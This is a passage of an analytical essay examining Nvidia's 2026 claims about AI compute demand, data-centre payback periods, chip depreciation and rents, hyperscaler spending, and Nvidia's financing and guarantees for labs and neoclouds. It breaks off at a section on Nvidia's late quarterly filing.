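Buyers can exaggerate their orders only so far, because someone who orders a gigawatt of machines also needs land, a building and a power connection, which can take years to arrange. Few companies would go to that trouble for machines they didn't want, so wholly fictitious orders are unlikely at the largest sites. Buyers could still order machines before they need them, though, and a wave of early orders would reduce Nvidia's later sales.

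The same delays can leave delivered chips idle. If a site's power arrives six months late, its GPUs may already be in a warehouse, earning their owner nothing even though Nvidia has booked the sale. Where power is the bottleneck, then, another delivery of chips raises Nvidia's revenue but not the buyer's. This is consistent with Kress's statement that every cloud is using all its Nvidia compute, because a chip that nobody has plugged in is not yet part of any cloud. Nvidia itself helped to secure the land, power and buildings for 4.25 gigawatts of machines for OpenAI at Portsmouth, Ohio. That is unusual work for a chip designer, and it suggests that a lack of ready sites was holding up its customers.

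### Are the tokens scarce?

A shortage of chips doesn't prove that tokens are scarce too. Kress said that compute, rather than technology or customer demand, limits the frontier labs' growth. If so, the labs should be turning away customers who would pay the current price.

Labs ration their products, for instance by capping how much a subscriber can use a model within a few hours, but these caps don't clearly show that more compute would raise revenue. A subscriber on a fixed monthly fee brings in no more money by using more tokens, so a lab might cap heavy users even if it had spare machines, if only to sell them a more expensive plan. A queue of customers willing to pay for each token would be much better evidence.

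Price data support Huang's claim less well. Token prices on Ramp fell in the same months that memory and short-term computing became more expensive. More efficient machines may explain some of the fall, but OpenAI would be unlikely to cut its price so deeply if paying customers were waiting for capacity.

Of the two largest labs, Anthropic would probably have gained much more revenue from another data centre in September than OpenAI would have in November. Anthropic paid a premium for short-term computing it could use at once, probably because it had customers waiting, though some of that computing may have gone to research. OpenAI's fourth-quarter sales shortfall reportedly came from slower demand, not from a lack of machines.

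## Do AI data centres earn back what they cost?

At the end of Nvidia's August call, Huang said that return on invested capital for $50 billion data centres was "now less than a year". Return on invested capital is normally a year's profit as a percentage of the money invested, so he presumably meant the payback period, the time an asset takes to bring in as much cash as it cost.

For this to be literally true, each data centre would have to bring in $50 billion more in its first 12 months than its owner spends on electricity, staff and repairs. That $50 billion is as much as OpenAI's total annualised revenue at the end of November. The data centre would also have to fill up almost as soon as it opened, and the payback time would have to leave out the years spent building it.

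The accounts of Nvidia's customers suggest a much slower payback. Amazon's cash from operations rose by $37.6 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, according to its October results (Amazon, 2026). It had spent about $116 billion on property and equipment in the previous 12 months, so the rise would have had to be about three times as large for that spending to pay back within a year. These figures imply a payback of about three years, but the estimate is rough. A busy AI data centre could pay back faster, because Amazon's spending also covers warehouses and data centres that won't open for a long time. But some of the extra cash came from Amazon's shops and advertising, which would make the payback on data centres slower.

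Lenders' behaviour is also hard to reconcile with the claim. Kress said on the same call that they typically want a long-term guarantee of revenue before they finance a neocloud's data centre, a guarantee they would hardly need if these data centres earned back their cost in a year.

### The yearly cost of a gigawatt

Huang puts the cost of a new gigawatt of data centre capacity at $60 billion, or $12 billion of depreciation a year if spread evenly over five years. A gigawatt running nonstop uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, which adds about $0.6 billion at $70 each. The owner would need to collect $12.6 billion a year to cover these two costs, but $60.6 billion, nearly five times as much, to earn back the investment in one year.

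The yearly cost depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. Up to $40 billion of the $60 billion goes to Nvidia, and much of the rest pays for buildings, power supply and cooling, which last longer than chips. The right-hand column below spreads the remaining $20 billion over 20 years.

| Assumed life of the chips | Yearly cost if everything lasts as long as the chips | Yearly cost if the other $20 billion lasts 20 years |
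|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $20.6 billion | $14.9 billion |
| 4 years | $15.6 billion | $11.6 billion |
| 5 years | $12.6 billion | $9.6 billion |
| 6 years | $10.6 billion | $8.3 billion |

These figures leave out staff, repairs and interest. An owner that borrowed the whole $60 billion at 6% and repaid it in five equal yearly instalments would also pay an average of about $2.2 billion a year in interest.

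OpenAI took in about $10.5 billion per gigawatt in 2025. That is slightly less than the lowest figure in the middle column, and it covers the costs in the right-hand column only if the chips last at least five years. OpenAI also has to pay its researchers and other staff from this revenue. But it earned the money on older and cheaper machines, and a new gigawatt should produce far more tokens.

Anthropic does better, taking in $1.72 in the third quarter for each dollar it spent on compute. At that ratio, a gigawatt that cost it $12.6 billion a year would bring in about $22 billion. That could be a good business, but the revenue is little more than a third of what a one-year payback requires.

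### What rents imply

A cloud company that rents its machines to a lab receives only the rent. Nvidia expects the 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio to hold about 1.5 million GPUs, or about 353,000 per gigawatt. If tenants used them 80% of the time, the owner would have to charge about $24.50 per GPU-hour to recover $60 billion per gigawatt in a year. To cover only depreciation and electricity over five years, it would have to charge about $5.10 per GPU-hour, or $3.90 if the buildings last longer.

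Actual rents are much closer to the lower figures. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that 75 providers post for 17 types of GPU. In November 2026 the median price for chips released since 2024 was $5.45 an hour. At that rent, the gigawatt would earn back its cost in about 4.7 years. Vera Rubin should rent for more than the Blackwell chips in this group, but large tenants on long contracts usually pay less than the posted price.

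The highest rents come closer to Huang's claim. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for Blackwell chips on Amazon's spot market, where a cloud company sells spare capacity that it can take back at short notice. Even at that price, a one-gigawatt data centre costing $60 billion would take about 21 months to earn back its cost.

An owner of cheaper Blackwell machines could earn back their cost faster. Ibarra and colleagues estimated the full cost of one such system at $2.36 per GPU-hour, or about $103,000 per GPU over five years. Renting out that GPU at $14 an hour for 80% of the time would bring in about $98,000 a year. Huang may have heard about a case like this, but $14 is a spot price for spare machines during a shortage. An owner that put a whole $50 billion data centre on the spot market would quickly bring the price down.

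### Burry's charge

Whether a payback of four or five years is good enough depends on how long the chips keep earning. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, started a public argument in November 2025 by accusing the hyperscalers of overestimating how long their machines would last, which makes yearly depreciation too small and profits too large. *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?* (Duprey, 2026) reports his estimate that profits would be overstated by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

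A company that buys $30 billion of servers and assumes they will last six years deducts $5 billion a year from profit. If it assumes three years, it deducts $10 billion a year. Assuming six years makes its profit $5 billion a year higher for the first three years and $5 billion a year lower for the next three. The cash it paid is the same either way. If it assumed six years and the servers turn out to be worthless after three, it has to deduct the remaining $15 billion all at once.

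The hyperscalers had indeed lengthened the useful lives they assumed for their servers. Microsoft and Alphabet moved from four years to six in the early 2020s, and Amazon reached six in 2024. In 2025 Amazon went back to five years for some of its servers because AI technology was developing faster, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half. The companies were buying similar equipment, so these opposite changes suggest that nobody knew how long it would last. Burry called the practice a form of fraud, which seems too strong, because the companies publish the lives they assume and any investor can redo the calculation.

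Burry's estimate comes to about $59 billion a year across the industry. Amazon and Alphabet alone made $68.7 billion in operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, so the hyperscalers would still be very profitable if he were right. But he made the estimate before they raised their 2026 spending plans, so the same mistake would now involve more money.

Dubach describes a memo in which Nvidia replied to Burry, arguing that its A100 chips, released in 2020, were still in heavy use. CoreWeave also defended its accounts, which assume that its chips last six years. Duprey reports that it pointed to five-year customer contracts and to older chips that had kept 95% of their value. That figure seems to come from H100 chips, released in 2022, that CoreWeave rented out again when a contract ended. If so, it measures the chips' rental price rather than their resale price.

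Heavy use of old chips is weak evidence on its own that they earn back what they cost. A ten-year-old taxi may be on the road all day and still earn too little to repay its loan. Burry's critics also need to show that old chips still command a good price.

### What older chips earned in 2026

In 2026 they mostly did. Sarı sorts chips into three groups by release date.

| Released | Median rent per hour, October 2024 | Median rent per hour, November 2026 | Change |
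|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 | +157% |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 | +19% |
| Before 2020 | $1.77 | $1.06 | −40% |

The middle group matters most for Burry's argument because it includes the A100 and the H100. The rent for such chips rose over these two years, while a company assuming a six-year life would have written off a third of what it paid for them, and one assuming three years would have written off two thirds.

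The medians are flawed because each covers whatever providers listed that month, and the newest group includes chips such as the B300 that nobody could rent in October 2024. The oldest chips also started out more expensive than the middle group, which suggests that the mix of models and providers strongly affects the medians. The indexes described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* should be more reliable, since they combine posted prices with surveys of what tenants pay under contract.

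But a separate index shows rents rising in the same way. The investor Tunguz reported that the rent for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks in the spring of 2026. Its premium over the older H200 grew from $0.28 to $1.80, which implies that the H200's rent also rose, from about $2.03 to $3.15, or 55%, even though a better chip was on the market.

At $1.60 an hour, a chip that is busy 80% of the time earns about $11,200 a year. Electricity costs about $600 a year for each kilowatt the chip draws, so its owner has good reason to keep it running. Even the oldest group of chips, at $1.06 an hour, earns far more than its electricity costs. Burry's critics were right that chips don't become worthless after two or three years.

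But they may have been right partly because of the shortage. When newer chips are hard to get, customers rent whatever is available. If supply catches up, rents for old chips could fall a long way before their owners would switch them off, because running them costs so little. The chips would still be in heavy use, as Nvidia says, but would no longer earn enough to justify depreciating them over six years.

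Scarce power could also lead operators to replace old chips, because new ones can do more with the same electricity, but at the November prices it makes more sense to keep the old ones. Suppose a site can power either one new GPU or two old ones. The new one rents for $5.45 an hour and the old pair for $3.20, so replacing the pair would bring in another $19,700 a year if the machines were never idle. At $40 billion per gigawatt, the new GPU and the Nvidia equipment around it cost about $113,000, which the extra rent would take nearly six years to cover. Replacement could make more sense if Vera Rubin produces as much as Nvidia claims and earns a much higher rent.

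### "Fungible and durable"

Kress told investors that Nvidia's machines were "fungible and durable", meaning that an owner can switch them to a different model, task or customer, and that they keep their value. The rents of 2026 support the second claim. She said this limited Nvidia's risk in supporting the labs, since someone else could use the machines if a lab couldn't pay.

Nvidia's chips are more flexible than chips designed for a single company's models. SemiAnalysis found that H100s could still be the best value for some training work, while the newest systems were suited to serving very large models. An owner can therefore move an old chip to less demanding work, but some jobs need newer chips. Tunguz argued that chips older than Blackwell don't have enough memory for the long inputs that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepts. The B200's rent also rose by twice the percentage that the H200's did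 that spring. If the two chips differed only in speed, their rents should have risen by about the same percentage.

The size of the largest customers is a bigger problem. According to Nvidia, the neoclouds together expected to have 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments alone come to 12 gigawatts. A neocloud could easily find new tenants for 100 megawatts that a start-up had given up. But if OpenAI gave up several gigawatts, it would probably be because demand for AI was weak, and other tenants would then take the machines only at much lower rents.

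The building can outlast the chips. Nvidia says the Ohio site could support several generations of machines over 20 years. That helps the site's owner, but each new generation means buying new chips, which make up most of the cost.

### What the hyperscalers spend

The largest buyers are spending more than their businesses bring in. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion in capital spending by four of them in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, reports that three of five technology giants had negative free cash flow in the same months.

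| | Capital expenditure, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Expected capital expenditure, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

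Ehsan (2026) wrote in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* that the five biggest technology companies could no longer pay for their investment out of their operations. That was true of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, but Microsoft still had money left over. Over 12 months, the four companies in the table had combined free cash flow of $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

Microsoft had planned to spend about $50 billion in the quarter but spent less because outside suppliers delivered some of its capacity late, so part of that spending has only moved to a later quarter. Alphabet's result was worse than its AI spending alone would have made it, because the company also paid a European Union fine of $5.2 billion and bought inventory for its new business of selling its own AI chips, called TPUs. But its free cash flow had already been negative in the second quarter, as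 Lounge Toritaro's *Alphabet（GOOGL）2026年Q3決算【3階建て米国株シリーズ第5回決算】* (2026) shows.

Negative free cash flow doesn't mean the investment is failing. An owner that pays $60 billion for a gigawatt of capacity and then collects $15 billion a year after running costs is $45 billion behind after one year and $15 billion ahead after five. A company that keeps buying more data centres each year can therefore report negative cash flow for a long time, even if every one of them eventually earns back its cost. If they did so within a year, though, the cash from last year's data centres would cover a large part of this year's spending, and the shortfall would be much smaller.

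### Borrowing and promises

Alphabet has begun to raise money from investors to cover the difference. In the third quarter its capital expenditure equalled 121% of its cash from operations, and it sold $28.7 billion of notes (a form of debt) and $12.4 billion of stock, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. These sales raised far more than the quarter's shortfall, so Alphabet was also preparing for later bills. To reach its 2026 spending target, it has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter.

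Alphabet has committed to spend much more in later years. Fitzgerald cites Alphabet's figures of $924 billion in future purchase commitments and $152 billion in leases that haven't started and other obligations. Together these equal more than six years of its cash from operations at the third quarter's rate. The commitments stretch past 2031, so they won't all come due at once, and some are for energy and for stock that Alphabet will resell. But they make it harder for Alphabet to cut back if demand slows.

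Meta's capital expenditure understates what it has agreed to pay for, because it leaves out some of the company's building. Meta owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, and it will lease the sites from 2028 and 2029. Its share of the construction cost is about $8 billion, but the rent it owes could be much larger.

Investors have become less patient with this spending. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% after its October results, the largest one-day fall in its history, although its cloud revenue had doubled. Weak advertising sales probably contributed. 王 also cites the credit-rating agency S&P, which expects six large buyers, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

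None of them has said it will cut back. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said the company could fund its plan and would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that in November Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth for fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75%. That would bring its revenue for the year to about $740 billion.

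### Profits before depreciation catches up

The hyperscalers' profits look much healthier than their cash flow. Amazon reported an operating margin of 13.9%, the highest in its history, and AWS and Google Cloud both earned more than a third of their revenue as operating profit. Alphabet's overall margin was 31.8%, down from 34.0% the quarter before. Meta's fell to 20% from 40% a year earlier, mainly because of a legal charge of nearly $10 billion. Without that charge it would have been about 35%.

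Unlike the cloud companies, which sell computing, Meta earns its return mostly through better advertising. It told investors that its personal agent, Muse, needed a great deal of compute. It expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which it said would let the agent become profitable once its revenue had grown. Meta was therefore describing a future profit, whereas Huang claims that tokens are already profitable and that data centres pay back within months.

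The cloud companies' margins are good evidence that their existing machines earn more than they cost to run and replace. They are much weaker evidence about the machines bought in 2026, because the cost of those machines is deducted from profit over several years. About 65% of Alphabet's infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally writes off over six years. The other 35% went on data centres with assumed lives of 7 to 40 years. If the data centres last 20 years on average, the quarter's $51.4 billion of spending will reduce profit by only about $1.6 billion a quarter, starting when the equipment comes into use.

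A full year of spending at that pace would eventually add about $6.5 billion of depreciation a quarter. If Google Cloud bore all of it and gained no revenue, its quarterly profit would fall from $11.1 billion to $4.6 billion and its margin from 36% to 15%. If the servers lasted only three years, the added depreciation would be about $12 billion a quarter, and Google Cloud would make a loss.

Alphabet is buying the machines to increase its revenue, and it will use some of them for search and video. Even if Google Cloud paid for all of them, it would need about $10 billion of extra revenue a quarter to keep its margin at 36%, plus enough to cover electricity and staff. It added nearly $6 billion in the third quarter. At that rate it could absorb the depreciation within a few quarters, as long as new customers kept arriving and prices held steady.

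The same calculation gives a less favourable result for the whole industry. If the top five hyperscalers spend the $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027 that Kress expected, and divide the money as Alphabet does, they will add about $264 billion of depreciation a year, or about $492 billion if the servers last three years. Electricity for the new capacity would cost roughly another $20 billion a year.

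Customers were spending about $672 billion a year on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If that spending kept growing by 55% a year, it would rise by about $940 billion a year within two years, enough to cover the new costs even if servers lasted only three years. If growth slowed to 25%, annual spending would rise by about $380 billion, which would cover the costs if servers lasted six years but not if they lasted three.

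Burry's argument therefore matters most if growth slows. The hyperscalers would probably face both problems at once, because weaker demand would also lower the rents of old chips and shorten the time they are worth running.

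## How much of the demand for its chips does Nvidia finance?

Many of Nvidia's customers don't have enough cash to pay for the data centres they want, and some can't borrow enough on their own credit. Nvidia has begun to help them by buying their shares, guaranteeing their bills and promising to rent capacity from them. Critics call this circular financing. The more of the demand for its chips Nvidia finances, the weaker its revenue is as evidence that AI users will pay for the computing.

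Nvidia hasn't published the share of demand for its chips that it finances. The closest figure is from its August call, when Kress estimated that labs relying on Nvidia's balance sheet would bring in roughly a quarter of its business in the next fiscal year. The terms of each arrangement determine how much of that is at risk, and for whom.

### An example with $100

Suppose a chipmaker invests $100 in a start-up, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chips cost $25 to make. The chipmaker reports $100 of revenue and $75 of gross profit. It has $25 less cash than before, and it owns a stake in the start-up.

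| | Start-up finds customers | Start-up fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's gross profit in year 1 | $75 | $75 |
| Start-up's order in year 2, paid from its own revenue | $100 | 0 |
| Chipmaker's gross profit in year 2 | $75 | 0 |
| Change in the value of the stake | 0 | −$100 |
| Chipmaker's total profit | $150 | −$25 |

The chipmaker's accounts for the first year are the same in both cases. The investment brought forward real demand in the case on the left, but in the one on the right the chipmaker gave away chips that had cost it $25 and recorded a sale it will never repeat.

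The investment may also have made no difference to demand. If another investor would have put in the same $100, the start-up would have bought the chips anyway.

Because labs mostly rent their computing, a dollar of support from Nvidia can lead to more than a dollar of chip sales. A new gigawatt of computing costs $12.6 billion a year. If Nvidia invested that much in a lab, the money could cover the lab's first year of rent, charged at cost, in a data centre for which Nvidia had already received $40 billion. The cloud company or its lenders would have paid that $40 billion, relying on the lab to find the money for another four years of rent.

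### Nearly $50 billion in the labs

Kress said Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs. In its quarterly report, filed the same day, Nvidia (2026) reported $99 billion in total equity investments and said it had promised another $25 billion, subject to conditions, to AI labs, infrastructure financiers and other private companies.

If a lab fails, Nvidia and the other shareholders bear the loss. Nvidia's loss on the investment is limited to the amount it put in, but it would also lose the lab's future orders, which the investment was meant to support.

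Kress called the sum a small fraction of Nvidia's expected free cash flow over the same period, but didn't say which period she meant. In the first half of the fiscal year, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares of all kinds, about 61% of its $69.9 billion in free cash flow. It also sold shares for $7.2 billion. Her statement could be true over several years, but it doesn't describe those six months.

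Vivek Arya, the Bank of America analyst, pointed out on the call that OpenAI and Anthropic were both designing their own chips. Some of Nvidia's money could therefore help its customers rely on it less. Huang replied that he was certain both would use Nvidia for a lot of their computing for a long time, and that his only regret was not investing more and sooner.

### $500 billion of other people's money

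In August, Nvidia named six big investment firms (Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR) that would set up financing platforms to raise more than $500 billion for AI data centres. This was the largest figure Nvidia announced that month, and the least certain. At $60 billion per gigawatt, the money would build about 8 gigawatts and bring Nvidia as much as $330 billion in sales.

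Kress told investors that the labs "will be able to" build with this money, but the filing describes memorandums of understanding, which are statements of intent, and says they may not lead to final agreements. So in August the $500 billion was a target, and nobody had yet committed the money.

The outside investors would decide which projects to fund and would bear most of the losses. Nvidia may choose to share some of the risk by offering "residual-value support" on parts of some projects, which means guaranteeing a minimum future value for the machines. In a hypothetical case, a lender expects its machines to sell for $2 billion after five years, and Nvidia promises to cover any shortfall below $1.5 billion. If the machines sell for only $500 million, Nvidia pays $1 billion and the lender absorbs the other $500 million. Nvidia would lose the most on such a promise if old chips lost their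 value quickly, as Burry predicted.

If the firms do raise the money on their own judgment, that will be better evidence for Huang's claim than Nvidia's own investments, because professional lenders would be risking their clients' savings on the belief that the data centres can pay. Each guarantee Nvidia added would weaken that evidence.

### How Nvidia gets "paid twice"

Nvidia has offered to provide part of the revenue guarantee that lenders want from a neocloud. Under this take-or-pay commitment, Nvidia pays for a set amount of capacity whether or not anyone uses it. In return, it receives a share of the neocloud's revenue above the guaranteed minimum. Kress said Nvidia would be "paid twice", first for the hardware and then through the rent.

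Suppose a neocloud builds a $6 billion data centre, and $4 billion of that goes to Nvidia, which makes about $3 billion of gross profit on it. Nvidia guarantees the neocloud $500 million a year for six years. If other tenants fill the building, Nvidia pays nothing and collects a share of the rent. If there are no other tenants, Nvidia pays $3 billion over the six years, which cancels its gross profit on the sale, though it can use the capacity it pays for. The neocloud's owners and lenders also lose money, because $500 million a year is far less than the data centre costs them.

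Nvidia's commitments to pay for neoclouds' computing capacity came to $36 billion in July and typically run for six years. A neocloud can take capacity back whenever another customer offers a better price. Nvidia will therefore pay less when capacity is scarce and more when demand slumps, which is also when its chip sales would probably be falling.

Kress said that Nvidia was not making loans and that independent lenders still judged every project on its merits. That is correct, but when Nvidia guarantees a minimum, the lender is partly judging Nvidia's credit. The guarantee can also lead lenders to accept a project they would otherwise have refused, which is its purpose.

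Nvidia supports neoclouds and other customers in two further ways. It has guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of neoclouds' data-centre leases, and the neoclouds have set aside $712 million against this. It has also signed leases worth $20 billion, lasting about fifteen years, on buildings it expects to hand over to others before they open. If nobody takes them over, Nvidia will have to pay the rent.

### Guarantees for two labs

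Nvidia's largest single promise is to pay defined parts of OpenAI's rent and electricity bills at the 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio, up to a total of $105 billion, if OpenAI defaults in certain ways. OpenAI will rent data centres there from SB Energy, a company linked to the Japanese investor SoftBank.

Nvidia owes none of this yet. Each of the nine construction phases has its own guarantee, which generally starts when OpenAI's lease on that phase starts. Nvidia expects the first to start in fiscal 2029. The amount guaranteed should then fall over each 20-year lease. All the guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating, so Nvidia carries the risk for as long as OpenAI is a weak borrower, which is when Nvidia is most likely to have to pay.

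SB Energy and its lenders would bear any losses beyond the guaranteed payments. The guarantees also don't cover the chips, which could cost $170 billion for the whole site at $40 billion per gigawatt. Whoever finances the chips would bear any losses on them.

In exchange, the site will use Nvidia's machines almost exclusively. At a gross margin of 72%, filling the site with machines once would earn Nvidia about $122 billion in gross profit, which exceeds the maximum it could have to pay. The deal looks reasonable if OpenAI fills the site and pays for several years, but much worse if OpenAI defaults after the buildings open and before Nvidia has delivered most of the machines.

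Nvidia disclosed far less about its other promise, to support the credit of another frontier lab for nearly 2 gigawatts of computing. Kress named neither the lab nor the amount, and said only that the lab had also secured substantial Nvidia capacity without this help. If the terms matched those in Ohio, where the cap is about $25 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia could be liable for nearly $50 billion. The filing's list of guarantees doesn't include this arrangement. Lenders usually ask for such support to ensure that someone else will pay if the borrower can't, so Nvidia probably bears the first loss on whatever part it covers.

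### What the $500 billion total contains

Arya added up the commitments that Nvidia had disclosed and got about $500 billion, a different sum from the $500 billion that the investment firms hope to raise. He asked whether his total represented Nvidia's "ecosystem investments". The filing's figures show that most of the commitments are not investments of that kind.

| Commitment, July and August 2026 | Amount | Mainly for |
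|---|---|---|
| Memory, manufacturing and other supplies | $279 billion | Nvidia's own products |
| Cloud computing for its research | $29 billion | Nvidia's own use |
| Data-centre leases for its engineers | $25 billion | Nvidia's own use |
| Equipment and buildings | $8 billion | Nvidia's own use |
| Promised equity investments | $25 billion | Labs, financiers and others |
| Take-or-pay agreements | $36 billion | Neoclouds |
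| Leases to hand over to others | $20 billion | Customers |
| Guarantees of neoclouds' leases | $3.5 billion | Neoclouds |
| Guarantees for the Ohio site | $105 billion | OpenAI |

The first four rows come to $341 billion. The other five, which are support for customers and partners, come to about $190 billion, or a little over a third of the total. Nvidia rents the $29 billion of cloud computing for its own research, but a critic could fairly count it as support because the companies it rents from also buy its chips. Tunguz (2026) reached a higher total of $581 billion by including the shares that Nvidia already owned.

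Nvidia's supply commitments don't create demand for its chips. Nvidia makes them because it expects demand, and it would bear the loss if customers stopped ordering, although it can cancel or reschedule some of the agreements. The commitments grew from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion by November, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

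Arya also asked how much cash Nvidia would need for its commitments in fiscal 2028. Kress didn't give a number, but the filing shows that only about $9 billion of the support for customers and partners falls due that year, with $6 billion for the take-or-pay agreements and $3 billion for investments. Nvidia could easily pay that, and would pay less if other tenants took the neoclouds' capacity. The large guarantees come later, when it is much harder to predict whether OpenAI will be able to pay its rent.

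### A quarter of next year's business

Kress expected a quarter of Nvidia's business to come from labs "for which we expect to leverage our balance sheet". Nvidia's August forecast implied revenue of about $720 billion in fiscal 2028, so these labs would account for about $180 billion. Nvidia won't pay that whole amount itself, because the labs have their own revenue and other investors and can buy some capacity on their own credit. The $9 billion of cash due that year is 5% of $180 billion.

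But the cash that Nvidia pays is a poor measure of how much demand depends on its support. A guarantee that never costs Nvidia anything may still have persuaded a lender to finance an entire data centre. There is some reason to think that Nvidia's support has this effect, because Nvidia argues in its filing that labs and neoclouds currently can't secure long contracts and cheap financing on their own, and that this could slow its growth. Kress made the same point to explain why Nvidia helps them. It is also the critics' best evidence, since it implies that some of these sales would otherwise come later or not at all.

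The share could be higher than a quarter, because Kress counted only labs. She said the rest of the chips would go to customers with investment-grade credit (a rating that marks a borrower as fairly safe) or to customers "backed by" a company with that rating. Nvidia has good credit, so a neocloud with an Nvidia guarantee might count as backed, but she didn't say whether it would.

In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia bought $42.4 billion of shares in other companies, equal to 24% of its revenue. If those companies spent 70% of the money on compute, as AI companies typically do with venture capital, and two thirds of that reached Nvidia, it would have received about $20 billion back, or 11% of its revenue. This rough estimate of the direct share is probably too high as a measure of cash returned within those months, since some of the companies weren't customers and others will spend the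 money over years. It may still be too low as a measure of the orders that the money made possible, because a year's rent for computing machines can support the purchase of machines worth several times as much.

If Nvidia lost the labs' $180 billion altogether, its revenue in fiscal 2028 would still be about $540 billion, 27% more than the year before. Other buyers might also take some of the unsold machines, since customers' forecasts exceeded supply by about $127 billion. But both figures overstate the demand that would remain without the labs, because hyperscalers are ordering many of their machines to rent to labs, and part of the unmet demand comes from the labs.

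### Profit that hadn't arrived as cash

Nvidia's August accounts show another way it helps its customers. Its net profit for the quarter was $59.7 billion, but its operations brought in only $24.1 billion of cash, and the accounts show the reason for the difference (Nvidia, 2026).

| | Quarter to 26 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Net profit | $59.7 billion |
| Gains on shares it owns, which brought in no operating cash | −$7.8 billion |
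| Increase in unpaid customer bills (receivables) | −$22.3 billion |
| Increase in stocks of parts and products | −$5.8 billion |
| Prepayments and other assets | −$5.5 billion |
| Everything else | +$5.8 billion |
| Cash from operations | $24.1 billion |

Unpaid bills account for most of the gap. They normally rise with sales, but customers were also taking longer to pay. Tunguz noted that the average time to collect a bill had risen from 45 days to 60. If it had stayed at 45, customers would have owed Nvidia about $48 billion at the end of July instead of $63 billion. Slower payment therefore explains about $15 billion of the increase, and higher sales explain the rest.

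Kress attributed this to longer payment terms for certain investment-grade customers. According to the filing, Nvidia gives these buyers between 90 days and a year to pay, to help them with large data centres, whereas it normally expects payment shortly after delivery. Tunguz presents the longer terms as a way to fund the smaller buyers, whose purchases were growing faster than the hyperscalers'. That doesn't fit Kress's account well, because many of the smaller buyers don't have investment-grade credit.

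If Kress is right, Nvidia will probably collect the money. Even so, it is lending to its customers for a few months, free of charge as far as its disclosures show, while several of the hyperscalers are spending more cash than they bring in. Five direct customers owed 70% of the debt, or about $44 billion.

Longer payment terms can also bring sales forward. A company that would have waited until its new building was earning money can order earlier if the bill comes a year later. The accounts can't show how often this happened. Receivables growing faster than sales for several quarters would be a warning sign, but a rise in one quarter could come from a few very large orders.

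When an AI lab that Nvidia has invested in raises money at a higher valuation, Nvidia can record the increase in the value of its stake as profit. It recorded $23.7 billion of such gains in six months, about 17% of its profit before tax. A lab's valuation depends partly on the computing it has secured, sometimes with Nvidia's support, so Nvidia's help can raise the value of its own stake. A fall in valuations would reverse these gains.

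Nvidia's operating profit of $63.7 billion excludes these gains, so its main business is profitable without them. Excluding them also makes recent growth look better. Net profit rose by 2% from the previous quarter, when the gains were twice as large, while adjusted net profit, which excludes them, rose by 18%.

### Lucent and Nortel

Critics compare Nvidia with the companies that sold telecom equipment around 2000. Two of the largest, Lucent and Nortel, lent young phone and internet companies money to buy networks. Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one of them, Winstar, which went bankrupt in 2001. When such customers failed, their suppliers lost both the loans and future orders. Lucent's annual revenue fell by more than half in two years.

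Like Winstar, the customers Nvidia supports want to build faster than their own credit allows. Kress acknowledged on the August call that the labs were growing faster than their balance sheets could support. She argued that the comparison with circular financing was wrong because the labs had proven technology and rapidly growing use, and because the machines could be redeployed. Fortune (2026) summed up her case as low risk for a high reward.

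Her first argument is the better one, but it is strongest for Anthropic, which seems to need Nvidia's financial support least. Anthropic roughly covers its operating costs, which few of the failed telecom companies did. OpenAI still makes heavy losses, and its guarantee is the largest.

In the second argument, a new tenant would help the owner of the machines and its lenders, but Nvidia could still lose a sale because that tenant would have less reason to order new machines. In Ohio, Nvidia has guaranteed rent and electricity for buildings rather than the chips inside them. A replacement for OpenAI would have to want several gigawatts at that location, and the exclusivity terms would generally require it to use Nvidia's hardware. Google, which has its own chips, would therefore be an unlikely candidate.

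Nvidia's finances are much stronger than Lucent's were. Its operating profit was $77.5 billion in the quarter it reported in November. At that rate, it would take about seven and a half months to earn the $190 billion it has promised in support, and it couldn't lose all of that at once. If the labs collapsed, Nvidia would probably lose far more in sales than on its guarantees. It therefore seems that the telecom precedent is a reason to discount Nvidia's revenue from customers it supports, but not a good guide to whether the company would survive a slump.

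### The late quarterly report

These figures depend on Nvidia's accounts, and in the autumn of 2026 the company found problems with its controls over them. It published its third-quarter results on 17 November but missed the 4 December deadline for filing its full quarterly report, the 10-Q, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026), this was its first missed quarterly deadline since 2006, and only days earlier Kress had expected the company to file on time.

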